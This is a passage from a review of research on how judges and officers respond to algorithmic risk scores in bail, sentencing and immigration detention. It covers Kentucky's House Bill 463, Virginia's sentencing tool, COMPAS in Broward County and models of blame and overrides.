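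In the simulation, better predictions alone would have lowered the rejection rate from 22.2 to 14.9 percent. The new decision rule added 8.3 points, which brought the rate to 23.2 percent and canceled the whole benefit. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people may already have risk in mind when they think about bail, but not about government loans.

### Did people really change their standard?

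The analysis uses the average prediction to measure what the deciders thought. But the average doesn't show how much they disagreed, and a change in disagreement can make the curve steeper by itself.

Suppose everyone detains a defendant if they estimate the risk to be above 45 percent. Their estimates average 30 percent for one defendant and 60 percent for another, and follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 22 points. About 25 percent of people will then detain the first defendant and 75 percent the second. If seeing a score narrows the standard deviation to 15 points but leaves both averages the same, the detention rates become 16 and 84 percent. Detention falls at low risk and rises at high risk, as it did in the experiment, although everyone still uses the 45 percent threshold.

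Advice from an algorithm can make people agree more. In an experiment reported in *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024), 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Those who reviewed their estimates with algorithmic advice ended up closer to one another than those who reviewed them without help. In Green and Chen's first experiment, many estimates matched the score exactly, which would also reduce disagreement.

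Greater agreement could explain the whole change in the bail results only if the spread of estimates shrank by roughly a third. Green and Chen report an average standard deviation of about 22 points, but they don't give separate figures for people who saw the score and people who didn't. In their appendix, they consider a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates, and find no significant change in participants' reported confidence. But people can agree more without feeling more confident. The loan results are better evidence against greater agreement as the explanation, because it should have made the loan curve steeper too, and it did not.

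The score may also have influenced the predictors more than the deciders. Only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had more reason to use it. Without the score, they rated defendants who had missed court before about 28 points riskier than similar defendants who had not. With the score, the difference was about 20 points. If deciders had ignored the score and kept detaining people with missed court dates as often as before, the same difference in detention would correspond to a smaller difference in perceived risk. The curve for this factor would then look about a third steeper, even though the deciders had not changed. The slope actually increased by about 45 percent. Deciders did respond somewhat to the score, since detention fell, but the difference between the two groups' responses could explain a good part of the result.

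The same problem affects the loan results. Without a score, predictors put the average risk of default at 38.5 percent, but only 15.3 percent of the applicants in the sample had defaulted. Deciders, who never had to estimate a number, may not have shared this mistake. If they did not, the score corrected the predictors' estimates but had little effect on what deciders thought, and the apparent rise in caution comes from how the researchers measured perceived risk.

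Green and Chen reject this explanation. Among the loan applicants whose perceived risk fell when participants saw the score, almost half were more likely to be rejected when deciders saw it. They find it implausible that the score lowered predictors' risk estimates while raising deciders' estimates. But only about 40 people decided on each applicant with the score, and about 40 without it. Even if the score had no effect on deciders, the rejection rate would rise by chance for about half of the applicants.

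In the exit survey, deciders who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk, and they gave the competing goals of bail and lending about the same priority as other participants did. Green and Chen conclude that people did not notice the change in their own behavior, but the answers are also consistent with deciders not having changed their standard. A future experiment could ask deciders for their own risk estimates after they had made all their decisions, so that the question could not influence those decisions.

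There is good evidence that detention followed average perceived risk more closely when people saw the score, but weaker evidence that individuals gave risk more weight. Defendants' chances of detention change either way, so the difference may not matter much to them. It matters more to a court deciding how to respond. If judges are giving risk too much weight, the court could remind them of the other considerations. But many courts would welcome the change if judges are only agreeing more, because similar defendants are then treated more similarly.

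### Less detention and a wider gap

At the detention rates Green and Chen report for each group, using the score would keep 22 more of every 1,000 Black defendants and 28 more of every 1,000 white defendants out of jail. Both groups are better off with the score if the chance of detention is all that matters, although the gap between their detention rates is wider. A court that stopped using the score to narrow that gap would jail more people of both races.

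In the simulation, better risk estimates without a change in the weight given to risk left detention about the same for both races. The new decision rule widened the racial gap in detention, but it also lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. If each decision is treated as a prediction, the rule raised the share that matched defendants' later conduct from 57.7 to 60.4 percent. Green and Chen's conclusion that changes in weighing counteracted the benefits of better predictions therefore fits the loan results better than the bail results.

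The fall in detention also depends on how risky the defendants seem. The average perceived risk in the experiment was just below 42 percent, where the two curves cross. In a court where most defendants seemed riskier than that, the same change would increase detention.

The wider gap still harms the group with the higher detention rate, which loses more jobs and spends more time away from family. Perceived risk also depends partly on arrest records, so giving it more weight increases the effect of any bias in policing on detention. By the standard of Jung and colleagues, the extra disparity is justified only to the extent that it reflects real differences in risk. In the experiment's sample, 39.2 percent of Black defendants and 30.6 percent of white defendants had missed court or been arrested again, but those figures include arrests and may reflect the same bias.

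Green and Chen also object that such a change happens without debate or oversight, even though how much risk justifies jail is a question of public policy. This objection applies even if the new balance is better than the old one. However, no legislature chose the exact balance that judges strike without a score, and it varies from judge to judge. To control the balance, a legislature would have to say how much risk warrants detention, whether or not its courts use scores.

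## How judges followed and overrode scores in practice

In 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless there was a reason not to, but left the final decision to the judges. Economists have since used court records from Kentucky and elsewhere to study what judges do with scores in real cases. Green and Chen assigned scores at random online, but only one study in these courts did so. The other studies have to separate the effect of the score from other differences between the cases they compare.

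### Kentucky's House Bill 463

Kentucky has had some kind of pretrial risk tool since 1976, but judges did not initially have to use it (Molyneaux 2024, *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*). The state's jail and prison population grew by 45 percent between 2000 and 2010, more than three times the national average, and lawmakers worried about the cost. From June 8, 2011, judges had to consider the score when they set bail. Release without a secured money bond became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though not for high-risk ones, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

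*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) describes the checklist that produced the score. A defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for having missed court on a misdemeanor or felony, 2 for earlier misdemeanor convictions and 2 for having no verified local address. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate range, and the default was release without money bail. If the same person also had no verified means of support, the total rose to 14, which counted as high risk, and the default no longer applied. A pretrial officer calculated the score, interviewed the defendant and presented the case to a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge then had a few minutes to decide.

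Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the law. Her main result is that judges released far fewer low- and moderate-risk defendants than the law recommended. According to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but it rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 percent.

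In the months after the law took effect, the share of people whom judges released without requiring them to post bail rose by 13 points, and by more among low- and moderate-risk people, The Intercept (2020) reported from Stevenson's study. Overall releases rose much less, probably because many of these people would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. Avoiding that payment matters to a poor family, but the legislature's aim was to have fewer people in jail.

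After the small rise, the release rate fell within a couple of years to below its level before the reform. Release without bail held up somewhat better, but more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson's explanation was that judges "were going back to their prior ways". She also found that the extra releases after the law came with more missed court dates and more crime before trial.

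The weakness of this evidence is that it compares Kentucky with itself at an earlier date. The state replaced the checklist with the PSA in July 2013, in the middle of the decline. Arrest practices changed too. If police stop booking people for minor offenses, the remaining defendants are harder to release, and the release rate falls even if no judge becomes stricter. The evidence also doesn't show what happens when a court gets its first score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law, so the new element for most of them was the default.

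Judges varied widely in how often they followed that default. Some granted release without a secured money bond to more than 70 percent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, overriding the default in nearly two cases out of three. Molyneaux writes that since 2017 Kentucky has used the score to release some low-risk defendants without a judge's involvement.

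### Places where detention fell

New Jersey, the usual counterexample, adopted risk assessment as part of a much broader bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. Because so much changed at once, the drop is weak evidence of the score's own effect. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges and that two governors in a row championed the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges run for election.

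A better comparison for Kentucky is a large Texas county that made risk scores mandatory for bail decisions. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found that judges there set fewer money bonds and that detention fell, mostly among poor defendants. They found no increase in violent crime before trial, but some evidence of a small increase in nonviolent crime. A mandatory score can therefore reduce detention when judges keep their discretion, though Kentucky shows that the reduction can be small and temporary.

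### Why two studies of one law read differently

Stevenson and Albright seem to contradict each other on race. Stevenson concluded that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she allowed for differing regional trends. Albright concluded that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

Much of the disagreement comes from geography. Judges in Kentucky's whiter counties responded to the law more strongly than judges in counties with larger Black populations. This alone can open a statewide racial gap, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. A hypothetical two-county example shows how.

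| | County X | County Y | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Released without money bail before the law | 30% | 30% | 30% of each group |
| Released without money bail after the law | 60% | 40% | 53% of white and 43% of Black defendants |

Before the law, there is no gap between Black and white defendants. Afterward there is a gap of about 10 points, although each county still treats its Black and white defendants alike. Stevenson's adjustment for regional trends is meant to remove this kind of difference. An analysis of whether judges discriminate between the defendants in front of them should remove it. But an analysis of what the law did to Black Kentuckians should leave it in, because they paid money bail more often than white defendants with the same score, whatever the reason. By Jung and colleagues' standard,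 this gap can also be unjustified, since it treats people of similar risk differently.

Albright's data allow a closer look inside each court. They cover 383,080 initial bond decisions about men between July 2009 and June 2013, made by 563 judges. Albright estimated an equation of this form separately for each risk level:

B = α + φ₁ × After + φ₂ × Black + φ₃ × (Black × After) + controls

B is 1 if the judge set no money bail and 0 if not. "After" is 1 for decisions made under the new law, and "Black" is 1 for a Black defendant. φ₂ is the racial gap before the law, and φ₃ is the change in that gap. If the share without money bail rises from 30 to 50 percent for white defendants and from 28 to 40 percent for Black defendants, φ₂ is −2 points and φ₃ is −8 points.

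Albright estimated the change in the racial gap in three ways. The simplest version showed the gap widening after the law. Adding what the judge knew about the charge, the defendant and the criminal record made little difference, so longer records among Black defendants do not explain the change. The last version also compared defendants who came before the same judge in the same month, which removes differences between counties and between judges. Those differences accounted for most of the change among low-risk defendants, but moderate-risk defendants still had a gap that did not exist before the law.

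The remaining gap is the part that resembles Green and Chen's disparate interactions, and Albright cites their experiment as a possible parallel. The same label, "moderate", may lead a judge to expect worse conduct from a Black defendant than from a white one. Albright calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right, since the pretrial officer may have told the judge things that the data do not record. A default can also produce such a gap without changing anyone's estimate of risk. If a judge set money bail for nearly all moderate-risk defendants before the law, the judge had little room for favoritism. Once the law prompted the judge to release some of them, the judge had to choose which ones, and could favor white defendants in doing so.

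Even the gap within courts does not strictly contradict Stevenson, because Albright measures whether the judge set money bail in the first decision, while Stevenson measures whether the person stayed in jail. If most of the Black defendants for whom judges overrode the default managed to pay, the gap in bail would hardly show up in detention. The gap could also be larger in detention if these defendants were less able to pay than white defendants.

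Albright's later work moved toward Stevenson's account. A draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) again found that Black defendants gained less from the default than white defendants with identical scores, but attributed this mainly to differences across judges. Judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations. Both researchers therefore agree that most of the gap came from differences across courts, but how much the same judge treated Black and white defendants unequally remains an open question. Molyneaux's reading, that the algorithm may be correct and judges introduce bias by overriding it, fits only unequal treatment by the same judge. A state can narrow a gap between counties by getting the less responsive courts to apply the default, whereas addressing a gap within a courtroom requires examining a particular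 judge's overrides.

### Leniency toward the young in Virginia

Virginia brought risk assessment into sentencing for a similar reason. A "truth in sentencing" reform had lengthened prison terms, and the legislature was worried about crowding. It asked for a tool to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. The state adopted the tool in 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud who have no violent conviction and for whom the ordinary sentencing guidelines recommend incarceration.

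"Diversion" means a lighter punishment than the guidelines recommend. Someone facing jail might get probation, and someone facing prison might get probation or a shorter stay in jail. A diverted offender can therefore still be locked up, which is why Virginia's diversion and incarceration rates add up to more than 100 percent. Neither rate changed much, with diversion going from 34 to 33 percent of eligible offenders and incarceration from 81 to 82 percent.

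Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores. People with low scores received shorter sentences than before, and people with high scores received longer ones. These changes largely offset each other and produced no detectable gain in public safety.

Judges sometimes override risk scores because of a defendant's age. Youth is among the strongest predictors of a new offense, so it adds heavily to a score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. If a 20-year-old with almost no record and a 45-year-old with a string of thefts have the same high score, a judge who cares about blame as well as risk will often be lenient with the first and follow the score for the second. Stevenson and Doleac found this leniency toward young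 defendants throughout their data. It makes the tool much less effective at reducing crime, because judges are deliberately disregarding one of its best predictors.

A researcher who assumes that judges want only to prevent crime will count every lenient sentence for a risky 20-year-old as a prediction error, even if the judge knew the risk. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason. This criticism applies less to Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York, where the law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court.

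Judges overrode the tool in both directions, rejecting 57 percent of its recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of its recommendations against it. These rates roughly match the actual diversion rate if the tool recommends diversion for 400 of every 1,000 eligible offenders. Judges would then divert 172 of those 400 and 162 of the other 600, or 334 in all, compared with 400 if they followed every recommendation. The gain of 66 is much smaller than one might expect from the 57 percent rejection rate alone, because judges also diverted many people for whom the tool recommended jail or prison.

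Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the risk scores. Incarceration would have fallen somewhat, but young people would have been treated more harshly because judges would not have discounted the points added for their age. A legislature might accept that trade-off, but requiring judges to follow the tool would mean choosing to punish young people more harshly, and supporters of risk scores had hoped for an improvement without this drawback.

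Judges in Virginia were more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score. Statewide, the racial gap in sentencing did not clearly change after the tool was introduced, but the 2019 draft contained some evidence that the gap widened in the courts that relied on the scores most. The scores may not have caused that widening, because courts that embrace a new tool may differ from others in many ways.

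The 2019 draft of Stevenson and Doleac's paper emphasized that scores affected sentences, that reoffending did not clearly fall, that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and that leniency toward youth was part of the explanation. The published version refers more broadly to judges pursuing "alternative objectives", and its main results also include the lack of a reduction in incarceration and the simulation.

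As in Kentucky, judges in Virginia varied widely around the statewide averages. The strictest diverted about 20 percent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 percent, so an offender's chance of benefiting from a low score depended a good deal on the judge. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* also found highly variable use of the tool in Virginia's sentencing data, and their survey found judges quite divided about risk assessment.

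### Just above and just below a cut-off in Broward County

ProPublica could not tell whether COMPAS caused high scorers in Broward County to spend slightly longer in jail before trial. In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, Cowgill (2018) used COMPAS's risk labels to test this.

Each COMPAS score from 1 to 10 is derived from a finer-grained raw score. Two defendants with almost the same raw score can fall on different sides of the line between 4 and 5, so the court sees one labeled "low" and the other "medium". On average, people this close to the line should be alike in every other respect. If those just above it stay in jail longer than those just below, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

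Cowgill found that defendants just above a COMPAS cut-off spent longer in jail before trial than those just below it. This is evidence that COMPAS affected pretrial detention in Broward County, even though the judge who handled most of the county's release hearings told ProPublica that he no longer relied on the scores. The difference was larger for Black defendants than for white defendants.

Among results from real courts, this one comes closest to Green and Chen's finding about influence, but it only partly supports their account. A larger jump means that the label matters more for Black defendants, but we can't tell from its size whether a "medium" hurts them more or a "low" helps them more. Differences in wealth could also produce the larger jump. If a judge raises the bond by the same amount for everyone with a medium score, people with less money stay in jail longer, which would widen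 the gap if Black defendants in the county are poorer on average.

The design also cannot show whether using COMPAS changed total detention, because it compares low scores with medium ones and has no comparison group without scores. If COMPAS led judges to release more people at the bottom of the scale and detain more at the top, total detention could have risen, fallen or stayed level without changing the jump at the cut-off.

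When risk labels change judges' decisions, even small choices about a score's inputs can affect defendants. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) examined Broward cases from 2013 to 2016 and found that data on a defendant's neighborhood hardly improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gaps in risk scores and false positive rates. In such a court, using this data would move some people across a cut-off because of where they live, with almost no gain in accuracy.

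### When overrides beat the algorithm

None of these studies can show whether a given override was a good one, because nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this selective labels problem with bail records from a large American city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

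To compare a judge with an algorithm fairly, both must release the same number of people, because jailing more people reduces misconduct. In a hypothetical example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. The algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest scores. The judge jails 50 people the algorithm would release and releases 50 it would jail, and the two agree on everyone else. Records show that 20 of the 50 people only the judge would release miss court or are arrested again, but nobody knows what the 50 people only the judge would jail would have done if released.

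Researchers can estimate the missing number from other judges' decisions. Courts like this one assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. How the lenient judge's released defendants behave is therefore evidence of how the strict judge's detainees would probably have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used these differences in leniency to estimate how often low-scoring defendants would commit misconduct if judges released all of them. If the estimate for the 50 in jail is 10, the judge's overrides added 10 cases of misconduct without increasing the number of people released.

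About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than overriding cases at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Bail judges in this city may consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct, so leniency toward the young or harshness toward an unpopular crime is not a legitimate goal that the comparison overlooks. These judges therefore have a weaker excuse than those in Virginia. The result still depends on extrapolation, since even the most lenient judge detains someone, and on how misconduct is measured. A judge who accepts several extra missed court dates to prevent one shooting would look unskilled if the measure counted a missed date and a shooting equally.

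As far as Angelova and colleagues could tell, the better judges drew more on relevant facts that the algorithm did not have and overreacted less to striking events. This fits the evidence from Allegheny County, and it may help explain why participants in Green and Chen's experiments, who had little such information, did so badly.

On these figures, forbidding overrides would improve the decisions of most judges, but it would also stop those who do better than the algorithm from overriding it. To restrict only the other judges, a court would have to keep records of overrides and analyze them much as the researchers did. A judge's own confidence is a poor guide to who does better if judges resemble the people in the experiments.

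Averages by judge also hide variation between kinds of cases. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed 27 judges in four courts about how they regard and use pretrial scores. According to TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), the judges often deferred to the score when the charge seemed to them to reflect poverty or addiction more than a danger to the public. Interviews can't show how often judges did this, but if they did, a single override rate for a court mixes cases in which the score largely decided the outcome with others in which it had little influence.

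The table compares the court studies, which do not all measure the same kind of detention or disparity.

| Place | Design | Effect on detention | Effect on racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail (Stevenson) | Before and after the 2011 law | Release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 points, then fell back | None detected in detention after allowing for regional trends |
| Kentucky, bail (Albright) | Change in the racial gap at each risk level, including within the same judge and month | Not measured; the study covers the type of bond | Wider gap in money bail, mostly between judges for low risk but partly within them for moderate risk |
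| Texas county, bail (Sloan and colleagues) | Before and after scores became mandatory | Fell, mostly for poor defendants | Not among the main findings |
| Virginia, sentencing (Stevenson and Doleac) | Before and after statewide adoption, with a simulation of strict adherence | No detectable fall in incarceration | No clear change statewide; some evidence of widening in courts that relied on scores most |
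| Broward County, bail (Cowgill) | Defendants just above and just below a score cut-off | Longer in jail just above the cut-off | Larger jump for Black defendants |
| Large city, bail (Angelova and colleagues) | Judges' overrides against the algorithm at the same release rate | Held equal by design | The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm were also fairer than it |

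## Why decision-makers respond to scores as they do

Before June 2011, a Kentucky judge might hear from a pretrial officer that a defendant was a "moderate" risk. After House Bill 463 took effect, the judge heard the same label, based on the same checklist, along with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail. Many judges' decisions changed. Economists have used this episode to study why advice affects judges, while researchers who interview judges or watch them work have looked at why it often doesn't.

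### Predictions and recommendations

To turn an estimate of risk into a recommendation, somebody has to choose the level of risk at which the advice changes. Albright points out that Kentucky recommended release without money bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points on its 24-point checklist. That covered about 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting such "lenient bail" in only 32 percent. The legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points to match what judges were already doing.

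Advice could influence judges by changing what they believe about the defendant or by changing the consequences they face for a mistake. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that a mistake in a bail decision is visible when a judge releases someone who then misses court, but when a judge sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether that person would have come back. Judges who worry about criticism therefore have a reason to be harsh, but a recommendation to release lets them share the blame if things go wrong.

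Albright puts this into a simple model. A judge sets money bail if

P(misconduct) × cost of a release that goes wrong > P(detention) × cost of detaining

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a defendant given lenient bail will miss court or be arrested again, and that the judge would then face criticism equal to a loss of 10 units. The expected loss from lenient bail is 2. Money bail carries a 50 percent chance that the defendant stays in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the loss from criticism to 7, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 1.4 and the judge chooses it, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 20 percent.

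The two theories make different predictions about Kentucky. If advice only informs judges, the recommendation should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. If advice also reduces the consequences judges face for a mistake, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not for high-risk ones, who received no recommendation.

### Two comparisons in Kentucky

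Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the checklist did not change. Judges heard only the risk level, but Albright reconstructed the points behind it. The new law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some offenses, so Albright excluded those offenses to avoid mistaking a change in policing for a change in judges' decisions.

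One comparison follows the risk groups over time, using high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without a recommendation. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. This method assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, but less than three months of data from before the law is a short period for checking that.

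The other comparison, like Cowgill's in Broward County, uses the "jump" at a cut-off. Here, the jump is how much more often judges granted lenient bail to defendants just below the cut-off than to those just above it.

| Cut-off | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

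The rate of lenient bail already jumped at the upper cut-off before the law. Defendants just above the line had the label "high", and more of them had an earlier felony conviction. Albright subtracts the old jump from the new one and attributes the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Since 16 percent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

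Some of the 6.2 points could still come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. The lower cut-off provides a check, because defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation and only the label differed. The jump at this cut-off before the law was 80 percent as large as the jump afterward, so Albright estimates that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases.

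In the other 20 percent, the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" was new, so Albright subtracts a fifth of that effect. The effect can't be more than 8.1 points, because four-fifths of it can't exceed the 6.5-point jump before the law. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a rise of 30 to 40 percent in lenient bail for marginal cases.

That range treats the 80 percent figure as exact, though it is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. If the true figure were 50 percent, the same arithmetic would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect. But for that to be the case, the label effect would have to be about 13 points at the upper cut-off, compared with 9.9 at the lower one, and felony convictions would have to have made no difference to judges.

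Albright's other check, which doesn't depend on the 80 percent figure, covers only people arrested for misdemeanors who had no points on the checklist. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label added almost no information. The rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Blame and other explanations

These results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction. The evidence that it worked by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright did not observe how much criticism judges faced or expected. The direct support is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Another version of Albright's abstract refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

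Other explanations are possible. Some of Kentucky's judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough of a reason. Others may have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted, whether or not anyone would criticise them for doing otherwise.

The recommendation may also have given judges information about risk. A judge can infer from the label "moderate" that a defendant is riskier than someone labeled "low", but not how risky either is. A judge who learns that the state recommends release for moderate-risk defendants may conclude that their risk is lower than the word suggests. The check on obviously low-risk cases makes this explanation unlikely for those cases, but it could explain part of the effect near the upper cut-off.

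Stevenson found that lenient bail later declined, which is also hard to explain with the blame theory, because judges could still point to the law if a release went wrong. They may have learned that the law protected them less than they had hoped, or attention to the new law may have caused part of the initial increase.

Elections provide a more direct test of how judges respond to public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame for releasing someone against advice would explain this pattern, but so would judges becoming harsher in general before an election.

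### A model of costly disagreement

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out what happens when a mistake has worse consequences for decision-makers who went against advice. They might face an audit or public criticism. The consequences might also be psychological, if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

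Let a be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and b the cost of releasing someone who does not. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost will detain a defendant whose risk is above

a / (a + b)

If releasing someone against a recommendation to detain adds a cost of d when the release goes wrong, the threshold falls to

a / (a + b + d)

When a and b are both 1, the threshold is 50 percent. An extra loss of 1 lowers it to 33 percent. A judge who puts the risk at 40 percent after considering everything, including the algorithm's advice, would then detain a defendant they would otherwise release.

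In this model, advice improves the judge's estimate of risk but distorts the threshold for detaining someone. The judge may therefore follow a recommendation despite good evidence against it from the hearing. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that advice can lead to worse decisions than no advice. They suggest that designers give the distorting recommendation less often and withhold advice when the algorithm is unsure. Removing explicit recommendations may not solve the problem, because a judge may treat a high score as a recommendation to detain.

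How much this matters depends on how good the judge's own information is. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides in one large city were no better than random, so discouraging them would have lost little useful information. The model also assumes that, apart from the extra penalty, the judge and the court agree on how bad each mistake is. If fear of blame already makes judges too harsh, the distortion caused by a recommendation to release could offset that harshness, as Albright suggests.

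The model is less convincing as an explanation of bail decisions in Kentucky. It includes an extra penalty for wrongly jailing someone against a recommendation to release, but nobody can observe that mistake in a particular case. Albright's version, in which the recommendation reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong, fits bail decisions better.

### Immigration officers lose an option

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change to Kentucky's. Its officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants, and they use a tool that could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, ICE removed release from the possible recommendations and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

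Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the tool became more severe and found that releases fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Hausman also found that before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterward, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

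The possibility of reversal gave officers a clear reason not to disagree with the tool, which supports the idea that advice changes incentives. But ICE officers are not independent judges, and many may have taken the new software as an order from management. ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the recommendations.

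Releases might have fallen even without the software change. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) describes a broader "no-release" policy in the New York City area under the Trump administration, in which officers detained low-risk immigrants wholesale. But a gradual crackdown would not by itself cause a sudden drop on the day the software changed, so the tool probably contributed.

Hausman's data did not include race or other demographic information. If the change halved every group's chance of release, it would have narrowed the gaps between groups by making all of them worse off. For example, release rates of 12 percent for one group and 8 percent for another would fall to 6 and 4 percent, cutting the gap from four percentage points to two.

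### How following advice changes a racial gap

If a score works by changing judges' beliefs, it narrows a racial gap in their decisions when they had overestimated the difference in risk between two groups and the score corrects them. Gillis and colleagues showed that a score that ignores race may fail to do this. The gap widens if scores differ by race more than judges had expected, which can happen when biased policing inflates one group's arrest record. The gap stays the same if the scores give judges no new information.

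If advice works by reducing blame, its effect on the racial gap in lenient bail depends on who receives which recommendation. Suppose the policy recommends lenient bail for 90 percent of white defendants and 80 percent of Black defendants, and each such recommendation raises the chance of lenient bail by 15 percentage points. The rate then rises by 13.5 points for white defendants and 12 points for Black defendants, so the gap widens by 1.5 points even though judges respond to the advice in the same way for both groups. If the policy recommended lenient bail for the same share of each group, the gap would not change. It could narrow if judges had feared more criticism for releasing Black defendants, because protection from blame would then affect those decisions more.

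When judges follow an algorithm's advice, for whatever reason, their decisions come to resemble its recommendations, including any racial gap in them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* found that an algorithm trained on New York City data recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although the training data did not include race.

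Suppose a risk tool's recommendations would produce an 8-point racial gap in detention rates, and judges follow them in a random half of cases and use their own judgment in the rest. If the gap in the judges' own decisions is 12 points, the overall gap is 10 points, and following the recommendations more often would narrow it. If the gap in their own decisions is only 4 points, the overall gap is 6, and following the recommendations more often would widen it. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed recommendations more often, which suggests that those judges' unaided decisions would have been more unequal than the recommendations.

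### Why some judges ignore scores

Advice can affect a decision only if the judge pays attention to it. In a study published in 2017, the sociologist Angèle Christin observed prosecutors and judges who had a pretrial risk tool. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), they felt threatened because others could use the tool to monitor their work and limit their discretion, and they resisted by dragging their feet and manipulating the data. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* reports that judges in one court effectively ignored the scores, which they thought devalued their professional skill.

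Pruss, by contrast, found that judges in Pennsylvania had overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool without seeming to fear it. Pruss interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and state sentencing commission staff. The judges called the tool "useless" and "a non-thing", and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized it.

The tool's history helps to explain how judges responded to it. The legislature had ordered the tool in 2010, and the commission received more than 100 public comments on its drafts, most of them hostile. In response, the commission removed the most controversial features one by one. The version introduced in 2020 showed judges the words "Additional Information" for low- and high-risk offenders and "NA" for everyone else, rather than a score. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt judges to order a report on the offender's background. But counties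 already had their own habits about when to order these reports, and many judges had learned little about the tool.

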